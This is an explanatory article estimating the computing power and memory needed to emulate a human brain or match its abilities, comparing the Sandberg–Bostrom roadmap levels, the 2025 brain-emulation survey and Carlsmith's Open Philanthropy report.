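# Computing power needed to emulate a human brain, compared with peak and sustained hardware performance

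## What is compared when a brain is measured against a computer?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer would run a model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does and for the same internal reasons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, outlines a procedure of scanning a brain's structure, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Much of the debate over whether it is possible has concerned hardware, partly because hardware performance can be quantified.

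A computer's speed is normally measured in arithmetic operations per second. A brain has no such rating, so researchers estimate one by choosing a mathematical model of the brain's parts, working out how many operations per second it takes to simulate each part, and multiplying by the number of parts. Sandberg and Bostrom's results range from 10^15 to 10^43 operations per second, depending on how small the modelled parts are.

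### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for receiving and sending signals. Its branches, called dendrites, collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon carries the neuron's own signals away. Pumps in the membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charge flows in and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the places where the neuron meets other cells.

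Neurons meet at synapses. At a typical synapse, a thin gap separates the two cells. An arriving spike triggers the release of neurotransmitters, chemicals that cross the gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, slightly raising or lowering its voltage. Modellers usually represent the expected size of this effect as one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the past activity of the two neurons, and these changes are part of how a brain learns. Brains also have slower chemical signals that spread through the tissue, direct electrical contacts between cells, and non-neuronal cells (glia) that may take part in the processing. Nobody yet knows how much of this detail a faithful model has to include.

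The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides these into about 69 billion in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and less than one billion in the rest of the brain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the total to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculates that such a small sample only places the average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study by Roberto Lent's group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the figure but recommends using it with caution. This uncertainty matters little for estimates of computing power, because even the lowest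 and highest figures Goriely gives, 61 and 99 billion, differ by a factor of only 1.6.

Synapse counts are less precise. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. The most precise figure, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex. Any estimate that multiplies the computation per synapse by the number of synapses has the same tenfold uncertainty.

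Firing rates, in spikes per second or hertz (Hz), are even harder to estimate. Recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, mostly in clinical patients, frequently average 0.5 to 4 Hz at rest, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 Hz or more during a task. Carlsmith chose a lower average, 0.1 to 1 Hz, mainly because of the energy that spikes use. He cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does. Electrodes also tend to pick up active cells and miss quiet ones. The energy argument seems the better guide to a brain-wide total, since it covers neurons that nobody has recorded. Multiplying Carlsmith's rates by his synapse counts gives between 10^13 and 10^15 spike arrivals at synapses per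 second.

### Emulation and simulation

The word emulation comes from computing, where an emulator lets a modern machine run programs written for an older one by reproducing the older machine's processor and memory in software. It tracks the stored bits and the rules for changing them, but ignores the voltages inside the original chips, which make no difference to the programs. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the idea to brains. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind them, at some suitable level of description.

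They also gave the distinction a formal version. Suppose a system has an internal state x, receives inputs I and produces outputs O, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

The rule f carries the state from one moment to the next, and g turns the state into behaviour. A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

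Taken strictly, this definition may rule out emulating a brain. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in starting conditions grows until two copies diverge, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that brains contain chaotic dynamics. But brains keep working despite their own noise. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires a model's errors to be smaller than that noise. The model's behavior would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

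Researchers have not settled what the state x should include. One modeller might record only which neurons spike and how strongly they connect. Another might divide each neuron into electrical compartments, each with its own voltage, or even track individual molecules. This choice, called the level of detail, affects the computing power an emulation needs far more than the exact number of neurons does.

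Zanichelli and colleagues kept the distinction and illustrated it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

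The same survey introduced the term minimal brain emulation for a model that meets the minimum requirements to count as an emulation. According to the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), such a model must cover almost all the neurons, take its wiring from an accurate connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which, at the level of single synapses), include a diversity of cell types, represent each neuron at least as a single point that gathers input and spikes, and operate on the timescale of spiking. The published report applies the word "whole" to a model with at least 90% of a brain's neurons, while the website sets the threshold at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. A model can meet these criteria and still predict the brain's activity badly, because accuracy is measured separately.

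No human-scale model emulates a particular person's brain. The largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, and according to one survey, researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Human-scale models therefore use wiring generated from statistics rather than copied from an individual. People still call them brain simulations, using the term broadly for any running model of brain activity.

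### How computers are rated

Computing speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point number consists of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and one operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exaflop/s is 10^18. FLOP, without the "per second", measures the total work in a job. A job of 10^18 FLOP takes a machine working at one petaflop/s 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

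A FLOP/s figure for a brain is always the computing power needed to run some model of it, because the brain itself does no floating-point arithmetic. Different models of the same tissue need different amounts. When one spike arrives at one synapse, the simplest model adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. Open Philanthropy also cites a model by Sarpeshkar that follows the synapse's response over about 20 milliseconds and needs 40 operations.

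Computers commonly store numbers in formats of 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter formats are less precise but take up less memory and usually allow more operations per second, so a speed quoted without its format is incomplete. Storing one weight for each of 10^14 synapses takes 800 terabytes at 64 bits and 100 terabytes at 8 bits. Emulating a brain may not require the longer formats. One estimate that Carlsmith reviews gives a minimum of 4.7 bits of information per synapse, enough for about 26 distinguishable strengths, and he guesses that 8-bit operations would be adequate for modelling synaptic transmission.

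Peak performance is the speed a machine would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy in every clock cycle. A processor with 1,000 units, each completing two operations per cycle at a billion cycles per second, has a peak of 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. This figure can be calculated without running a program. Sustained performance is the machine's average speed over the whole run of a particular program. If a program on that processor carries out 10^14 operations in 1,000 seconds, the processor has sustained 10^11 FLOP/s, or 5% of peak.

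Arithmetic units stand idle when data arrive too slowly from memory or from other processors, and on some workloads peak performance can be a hundred times sustained performance. Brain models are prone to this problem. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep all the arithmetic units in use, so he warns that his estimates can't be used directly to determine which actual computers would suffice.

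The slowdown is the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity, so a slowdown of 1 is real time. If a model needs 10^18 operations for each second of activity and the machine sustains 10^16 FLOP/s, the slowdown is 100, and a minute of brain activity takes an hour and forty minutes to compute. Such a model could still count as an emulation, because Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion allows for a difference in speed. A requirement in FLOP/s therefore normally refers to running in real time, and a slower machine could do the same work over a longer period. Running more slowly does not reduce the memory needed, because the machine still has to hold the state of the entire model.

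### Copying, matching and finding

People who ask how much computing power "equals" a brain may mean the amount needed to copy its workings, to match its abilities by any method, or to obtain software that does either. These amounts can differ greatly.

An emulation must reproduce a particular brain's internal dynamics at the chosen level of detail. It has to include whatever matters at that level, even if a method that needs less computation would produce the same behaviour.

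Matching a brain concerns only inputs and outputs. Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough for any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, such as writing code to solve a described problem or reviewing a scientific paper. He sets aside consciousness and continuity with a particular person, except to the extent that they consist in inputs and outputs. A faithful emulation would have the original brain's abilities, so enough computing power to emulate a brain is also enough to match it, though matching it might take less. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by looking at one old bridge. Counting the old bridge's bricks gives a number that is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. The brain is more like a bridge made of steel, so the builder must also work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel.

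Obtaining the software takes separate work, which differs between emulation and machine learning. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that emulating a brain does not require understanding how the whole brain produces intelligence, only a complete record of its low-level parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment. If they are right, the difficulty shifts to scanning and measurement. Machine learning produces software through training, which means running a system repeatedly while adjusting it. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about five million games. A computer that can comfortably run a finished system may be much too small to have trained it.

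AI forecasters compare computers with the brain because it is the only existing system known to have the full range of human abilities, which makes it a natural basis for estimating how much computing those abilities need. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil built well-known forecasts around the date when affordable hardware would become "equivalent" to a brain. Both recognised the objection that hardware does nothing without the right software, and offered further arguments to answer it. Open Philanthropy used the comparison less directly. The computing needed to train a system is related to the computing needed to run it, so Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used brain-based estimates as one input in calculating when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system.

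## How much computing would a detailed emulation of a human brain need?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the processing an emulation needs by multiplying the number of parts in the model by the operations needed to update each part and the number of updates per second. A model with a million parts, each updated 1,000 times per second at ten operations per update, needs 10^10 FLOP/s. Memory depends on the number of parts and the bytes needed to describe each one. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second follows the same method, with 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per connection per second.

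### The roadmap's levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished eleven levels of detail, adapting a list John Fiala presented at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to their roadmap. Level 1 represents information processing directly, as classic AI programs do, and level 2 represents whole brain regions and the links between them. Level 3 averages the activity of groups of neurons over time. Level 4 represents individual neurons and their spikes. Level 5 adds the electrical state of each piece of a neuron, including the ion channels in its membrane. Levels 6 to 9 add progressively more of the cell's chemistry, level 10 follows single molecules, and level 11 includes quantum interactions.

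The table gives their figures for a human brain running in real time. They made no processing estimate for levels 1, 2 and 11.

| Level | What the model tracks | Parts | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of neuron groups | 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and synapses | 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
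| 5 | Electrical state inside neurons | 10^15 compartments, ten variables each | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Metabolites and neurotransmitters (the metabolome) | 10^18 concentrations | 10,000 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10^19 concentrations | 10,000 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10,000 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 | Locations of those complexes | 10^21 states | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
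| 10 | Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

A compartment, the basic part at level 5, is a stretch of dendrite or axon so short that the voltage is nearly the same all along it. In heavily branched neurons, compartments are about 10 micrometres long or less. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed roughly one compartment per synapse, or 10,000 per neuron. Going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the processing by 10,000 but adds only a quarter to the memory, because the emulation mainly does more arithmetic, more often, on a similar amount of stored data.

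Some of these figures do not follow from their inputs. The level 4 figure is 10^18 FLOP/s, but 10^15 connections updated 1,000 times a second, at the roadmap's ten operations per update, need 10^19. The level 5 figure is 10^22, but the roadmap gives 1,000 operations per millisecond for each of 10^15 compartments, which makes 10^21. Reaching 10^22 would take 1,000 operations per update, with updates every tenth of a millisecond. The level 6 figure is multiplied correctly but assumes 10^16 compartments, ten times as many as level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom offered all of these as order-of-magnitude estimates and called them "quite debatable", so a tenfold error makes little difference to the overall picture, though it matters more when comparing one of the figures with a particular machine.

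An appendix to the roadmap contains a larger error. It estimates the processing needed to simulate 10^11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each, using the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard description of how ion channels produce a spike. At 1,200 operations per compartment, it gets a total of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. But 1,200 is the number of operations per millisecond, so the total should be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The same entry gives a memory requirement of 1.12 × 10^28 bits, although its inputs, 14 one-byte values per compartment, multiply to 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14,000 terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues repeated the larger number as the top of the roadmap's storage range. With both errors corrected, the appendix's processing estimate is within a factor of ten of the level 5 estimate, and its memory estimate is closer still.

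Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the workshop to decide which levels to concentrate on. The consensus favoured levels 4 to 6, which correspond to 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Two participants were more optimistic about higher-level models. Two others thought early emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9, although mature ones could run mostly at level 4 or 5. Fiala considered level 4 the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, and thought a full account of the brain's computation probably required level 6 or a more detailed level.

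The poll is weak evidence about biology. The roadmap thanks only 13 participants by name, several of them philosophers or computer scientists, and even their consensus spans a factor of ten million. The roadmap's figures have nonetheless become standard. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, an overview by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, highlights the same three numbers and finds a range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s across all the authors it covers. The group warns that some of those estimates do not look credible and that it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

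### Updating by the clock or by the spike

The level 4 estimate assumes that every synapse needs an update 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. If the average neuron fires about once a second, nearly all of those updates happen at synapses where nothing new has occurred. A program can instead leave a synapse alone until a spike reaches it. Two calculations show how much this matters:

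- By the clock: 10^15 synapses × 1,000 updates per second × 1 operation = 10^18 FLOP/s.
- By the spike: 10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 operations = 10^15 FLOP/s.

The results differ by a factor of 1,000. The synapse count accounts for a factor of ten, since using 10^14 synapses instead of 10^15 in the clock-based calculation lowers its result to 10^17. The update rule accounts for the remaining factor of 100. Updating only when a spike occurs makes updates 1,000 times rarer, but each update takes ten times as many operations. Better anatomical data could remove the uncertainty in the synapse count. The factor of 100 depends on how the modeller writes the program and on whether the biology allows updating only at spikes.

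The shortcut works when a formula gives the state of a neuron or synapse at any later time. Suppose a neuron's voltage is V above its resting value and decays toward it with a time constant τ. After a time t without input, the voltage is V × e^(−t/τ) above rest. If no input arrives for 50 milliseconds, evaluating this formula once replaces 500 steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no such general formula, because the voltage and the channels continuously affect each other, so a program has to solve them in small steps.

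Sandberg and Bostrom took a more general cost formula from a 2007 review by Brette and colleagues. For a program that runs by the clock, each second of brain activity costs about

c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p,

where N is the number of neurons, dt the time step, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. Updating a neuron costs c_U, and delivering a spike to a synapse costs c_P. An event-driven program, which moves from one spike to the next, pays only in proportion to F × N × p, but each event costs more because the program has to keep a queue of spikes in order.

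With 10^11 neurons, 10,000 synapses each, one spike per second and a step of 0.1 milliseconds, N/dt and F × N × p both equal 10^15. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore concluded that the two kinds of program would be about equally fast. This is consistent with the hundredfold saving above, because the formula assumes a program that updates its neurons at every step but its synapses only when spikes arrive. Far more computing is needed when each synapse has its own changing state and the program also updates all of those states at every step.

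The saving shrinks as neurons fire faster. At ten spikes per second, the spike-based total rises from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Bostrom's 1998 estimate of 10^17 operations per second assumed 100 signals per second at every synapse, far above the average rates that the brain's energy supply allows. At one signal per second, the same calculation gives about 10^15. Electrical contacts between neurons also weaken the case for computing only when a spike occurs, since current can flow through them without one. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that in a large, densely connected network, managing a huge number of simultaneous events can use up the computation saved.

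### The 2025 estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues made new estimates for two models. Their "simplified lower-bound" scenario uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs, leak back towards a resting voltage, and spike and reset when they reach a threshold. Each synapse's response rises and decays smoothly. Their "illustrative moderately complex" scenario divides every neuron into five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and uses Tsodyks–Markram synapses, which weaken as spikes use up their resources and then recover.

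For both scenarios, they counted the operations in the equations, following a method by Skocik and Long, and scaled the counts by the number of neurons and synapses. They assumed 16-bit arithmetic, 32-bit stored values and updates at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. They surveyed five organisms but estimated hardware needs for only four, because they found no reliable synapse count for larval zebrafish. The project's website, also by Zanichelli and colleagues, gives rounded totals for the two mammals. For the worm and the fly, the published text says only that a modern graphics processor (GPU) has enough speed and memory.

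| Organism | Neurons | Synapses | Processing | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | about 6,200 | within reach of a modern GPU | fits on a modern GPU |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | no reliable count | no estimate | no estimate |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 50 million | within reach of a modern GPU | fits on a modern GPU |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per cubic millimetre | 5–10 petaflop/s | 1–2 terabytes |
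| Human | about 86 billion | no settled count | about 10 exaflop/s | 1,000–3,000 terabytes |

The human figure, 10^19 FLOP/s, is the correct product of the roadmap's level 4 inputs. At 10,000 updates a second, it allows 10^15 operations per update, or one to ten per synapse, depending on the synapse count. A mouse brain of about 440 cubic millimetres has some 2 × 10^11 synapses, so 5 to 10 petaflop/s allows roughly two to five operations per synapse per update, and 1 to 2 terabytes is enough for one or two 32-bit values per synapse. At this level of detail, the estimates are mainly synapse counts multiplied by a small number.

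The 2025 figure is 1,000 times lower than the roadmap's level 5 estimate, even though the more complex scenario also uses Hodgkin–Huxley compartments. The main reason is that Zanichelli and colleagues gave each neuron five compartments, while Sandberg and Bostrom gave it 10,000. Over a human brain, that is about 4 × 10^11 compartments against 10^15, a difference of more than 2,000 times.

Zanichelli and colleagues also estimated the computing power needed if synapses are updated only when a spike arrives, and found that the total falls by several orders of magnitude in both scenarios. The result for the simple scenario is easy to reproduce. Simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion of them need between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Synapses that each receive a spike about once a second add a similar amount. A human-scale model of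 this kind could therefore need only about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

The more complex scenario has a higher minimum because its neurons are still updated at every time step. With five compartments per neuron and 1,200 operations per millisecond for each compartment, 86 billion neurons need 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s before counting synaptic activity. That is only about 20 times less than the website's rounded figure of 10^19 FLOP/s. A larger saving would require a way to solve the Hodgkin–Huxley equations with fewer operations, or a clock-based total for this scenario well above that rounded figure.

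Neither scenario sets an upper bound. Both leave out neuromodulators (the slower, spreading chemical signals), glia and long-term changes in synapses, so the model could not form new memories. The estimates also leave out the computing needed to fit a model's parameters to experimental data before running it. Zanichelli and colleagues found that this amount varies too much with the model, the data and the fitting method for a reliable general estimate.

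### How much biological detail is enough?

The choice of level relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on the details of what happens at smaller scales. Physicists can predict the growth of light in a laser, for example, without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack this property, because small eddies alter large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one scale, somewhere between atoms and whole regions, below which the details can be ignored. They accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists.

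Within the range that the workshop favoured, dendrites have the largest effect on the estimate. Inputs on the same dendritic branch can reinforce one another and set off a local spike, so a branch does some processing of its own. Many models leave this out and treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments, each of which needs about as much computation as a whole point neuron. Modelling thousands of compartments per neuron therefore increases the computation needed for the neurons by three to four orders of magnitude.

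Nobody has shown that an emulation would need thousands of compartments per neuron. A 2006 review by Herz and colleagues, which Sandberg and Bostrom cite, concluded that models with a few compartments can perform most of the computations known to matter for particular tasks, with the possible exception of some nonlinear processing in dendrites. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe methods for merging compartments while keeping a neuron's responses nearly the same. The error grows gradually as compartments are merged, with no obvious stopping point, and there is no established rule for how many are enough. The answer also depends on the input patterns used in the test, because a reduced neuron that responds correctly to simple inputs may fail on more complex ones.

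Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, used a detailed computer model of one layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron from the cortex. They simulated its responses to many different inputs, then trained artificial neural networks to predict those responses millisecond by millisecond. An accurate match required a network of five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors, which are channels that need both a neurotransmitter and an already raised voltage to open fully, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the way these receptors make inputs on a dendrite interact.

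People sometimes take this result to mean that each neuron needs the computing power of a deep network. The networks had millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. If ten million parameters each take part in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, one neuron needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and 10^11 neurons need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is close to the computing power needed to model 10,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron directly.

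But the size of a successful network shows only what is sufficient for that type of network. Spieler and colleagues (2024), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell with fewer than ten thousand parameters, using a model neuron whose internal memory fades at several speeds. By the same rough arithmetic, 10^11 such neurons would need about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times less. The later result seems the better guide to how much computing dendritic processing needs, since a more suitable design achieved the same match. However, both studies copied a computer model of a neuron, and neither tested whether a brain built from the copies would learn and adapt as the original would.

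Simplified equations can similarly reduce the computation needed for spiking. Eugene Izhikevich's 2003 model uses two variables per neuron and, by his own count, needs 13 operations per millisecond, compared with 1,200 for the Hodgkin–Huxley model. He credited it with reproducing 21 features of real neurons' firing, against 19 for Hodgkin–Huxley. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing Skocik and Long, note that the simpler model's behaviour can change with the time step and that accurate results can take hundreds or even thousands of operations per millisecond. The choice of equations matters far more when they run in every compartment than it does for point neurons. Even with the full Hodgkin–Huxley equations, 10^11 point neurons need about 10^17 FLOP/s, less than the roadmap's figure for synapses.

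Halving the time step usually doubles the computing needed. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fires first, with a precision finer than 5 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore thought it prudent to resolve spike times to within about a millisecond or less. Ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds, and a model that followed individual channels and enzymes would need steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter still.

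Long-term plasticity, the lasting change in synaptic weights, is harder to leave out. An emulation without it would resemble a severely confused person who can't form new memories. Researchers have identified about 200 kinds of molecule involved in plasticity, but many may be parallel ways of doing the same few things. Sandberg and Bostrom considered it likely that a handful of variables per synapse would cover most observed changes. In that case, a level 4 model might need several times as much computing power. If the model had to simulate the underlying chemical reactions in every synapse, it would belong at level 6 or below.

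Neuromodulators and glia probably add more to the scientific work than to the processing. Dopamine released at one synapse can reach others up to 20 micrometres away and lasts for around 100 milliseconds, so a model could track it on a grid with relatively slow updates. A grid of cubes 10 micrometres wide would need 1.4 × 10^12 cubes to cover the brain. Tracking 200 substances in each cube, with 100 updates a second and ten operations per substance per update, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A grid ten times finer in each direction would multiply this by 1,000, and might be necessary for substances that act only close to where they are released. Glia could raise the memory needed at least tenfold, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, but their calcium signals change over seconds. Ten times as many parts updated 1,000 times less often would add only 1% to the processing.

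The same reasoning casts doubt on the 10^25 FLOP/s estimate for level 6, which updates every chemical concentration 10,000 times a second. Chemical processes in neurons take from less than a millisecond to weeks. If ten updates a second were enough for most of them, the slow chemistry would need about 10^22 FLOP/s, no more than the roadmap's estimate for the electrical activity. The fast reactions would still need short time steps, and nobody knows what share of the total they make up. The memory requirement would stay the same, since slowly changing concentrations need as much storage as fast ones.

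Evidence from genetics suggests that some molecular detail matters. Linssen and Koene cite studies that link hundreds of places in the genome to differences in intelligence-test scores, each with a tiny effect. One of the better understood genes, COMT, codes for a protein that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and a common variant of the gene improves working memory. A model that left out dopamine levels would miss this effect. But an emulation might not need to simulate the protein itself, because a correctly measured rate of dopamine breakdown might capture the same difference with a single number.

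The case for simulating single molecules is much weaker. Simulations of individual atoms usually cover nanoseconds or less, and a few microseconds at most, while many important ion channel processes take milliseconds to seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such simulations to supply data for simpler models and see no realistic prospect of simulating a whole brain this way. Some physicists have proposed that quantum effects are essential to the mind, which would make any estimate for an ordinary computer irrelevant. Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence for this beyond ordinary quantum chemistry. They cite Max Tegmark's calculation that the proposed quantum states would break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neural activity occurs.

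A direct way to narrow the range of estimates would be to model the same small piece of tissue at several levels of detail and see when its behaviour changes. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed building a "gold standard" model at the highest practical resolution, then simplifying it until noticeable errors appeared. Linssen and Koene would also test the emulated individual's skills, because simplifications that seem harmless individually could interact. The acceptable error would depend on the purpose. Someone who wanted an emulation of their own brain might be willing to pay for detail that makes no difference to most tests.

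## How much computing would match the brain's abilities without copying its parts?

A machine that only has to match a brain's abilities can leave out any biological detail that doesn't affect them. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020), who consulted more than 30 experts, describes four ways of using the brain to estimate how much computing power such a machine would need. His estimates are meant to be sufficient, and the true minimum may be well below them.

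### Modelling the mechanisms that matter

Carlsmith gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's parts in just enough detail to reproduce its performance. The arithmetic resembles that of an emulation estimate, but the standard of detail is lower. A process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that sends the right signals in response to those it receives can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. Carlsmith divides the total into three terms:

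total FLOP/s = FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other signals.

Standard signalling includes the effects of spikes at synapses and the process that determines whether each neuron fires. For the synapses, Carlsmith starts from 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second in the brain and allows 1 to 100 operations for each. One operation is enough for the simplest synapse model, and 100 is somewhat more than Sarpeshkar's model needs. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

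Estimates of the computing needed for neurons' firing decisions span the same range. A brain has far fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to update each neuron at every time step, even when no spike arrives. Carlsmith's low figure treats each neuron as a unit common in artificial neural networks, which outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. At one operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds, 10^11 neurons need 10^13 FLOP/s. His high figure, 10^17 FLOP/s, is for running a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron. Izhikevich's simpler model would need about 10^15 FLOP/s.

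Carlsmith's best guess is that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary to match the brain's abilities. One piece of evidence in the full Open Philanthropy report is a circuit of about 30 neurons in crustacean stomachs, which produces rhythms that control muscles. Single-compartment models reproduce these rhythms well, and very different settings of the neurons and synapses give nearly the same result. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, pointed out that its biology also ensures smooth transitions between modes of operation, which most computational models fail to capture.

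Tests on single neurons have a similar limitation. Open Philanthropy cites a 2012 review by Naud and Gerstner in which simplified models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells. The experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, so the tests bypassed any processing in the dendrites.

Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in the computing needed for firing decisions. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers at the time, suggested why they might add little. Many forms of dendritic processing apply a nonlinear function to the sum of a few inputs, and a branching tree cannot have more of these local sums than it has inputs. For example, a neuron might have 1,000 inputs, with each addition taking one operation and each nonlinear function taking ten.

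- A point neuron needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 operations per update.
- A neuron with ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, needs 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120.

Even with a separate function for every input, the extra cost is only about 11 times that of the point neuron.

This argument is weaker if the program processes synapses only when spikes arrive. If each of the 1,000 inputs carries one spike per second, the neuron receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one operation to process. Evaluating 100 branches every millisecond, at ten operations each, takes 1,000 operations. According to Open Philanthropy's report, dendrites could raise the computing estimate by a factor of 100 or 1,000 in this way, although a program might not need to evaluate the branches at every step.

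The computing needed for learning is also hard to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Carlsmith compared several possible mechanisms, relying mostly on comments from experts. Hebbian rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the neurons it connects, and need perhaps three to five operations per update. Gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computing needed to run a network, because each learning step is a second pass through it in reverse. Benna and Fusi's synapse model has several linked variables that change at different speeds, which helps to stop new memories from overwriting old ones. It might multiply the computing needed by 2 to 30.

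If the basic signal needs only a few operations, allowing up to 100 per spike arrival would cover all of these. More could still be needed. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists Open Philanthropy consulted, suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other signals, even if important to its performance, would add much to an estimate of the computing needed that already covers standard signalling and learning. Neuropeptides, a class of larger signalling molecules, diffuse slowly to whole groups of cells, and a neuron may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but according to one estimate each non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

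Electrical contacts between neurons are harder to dismiss. A model might have to update them every millisecond, a thousand times as often as a synapse that receives one spike per second. Their updates would outnumber those at ordinary synapses unless the contacts were about a thousand times rarer. Open Philanthropy's estimate allows little computing for them, mainly because Carlsmith had the impression that experts consider their role minor.

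The method's weak point is that nobody knows which level of description captures how the brain processes information. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated 6502, an early microprocessor whose workings they could observe completely. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

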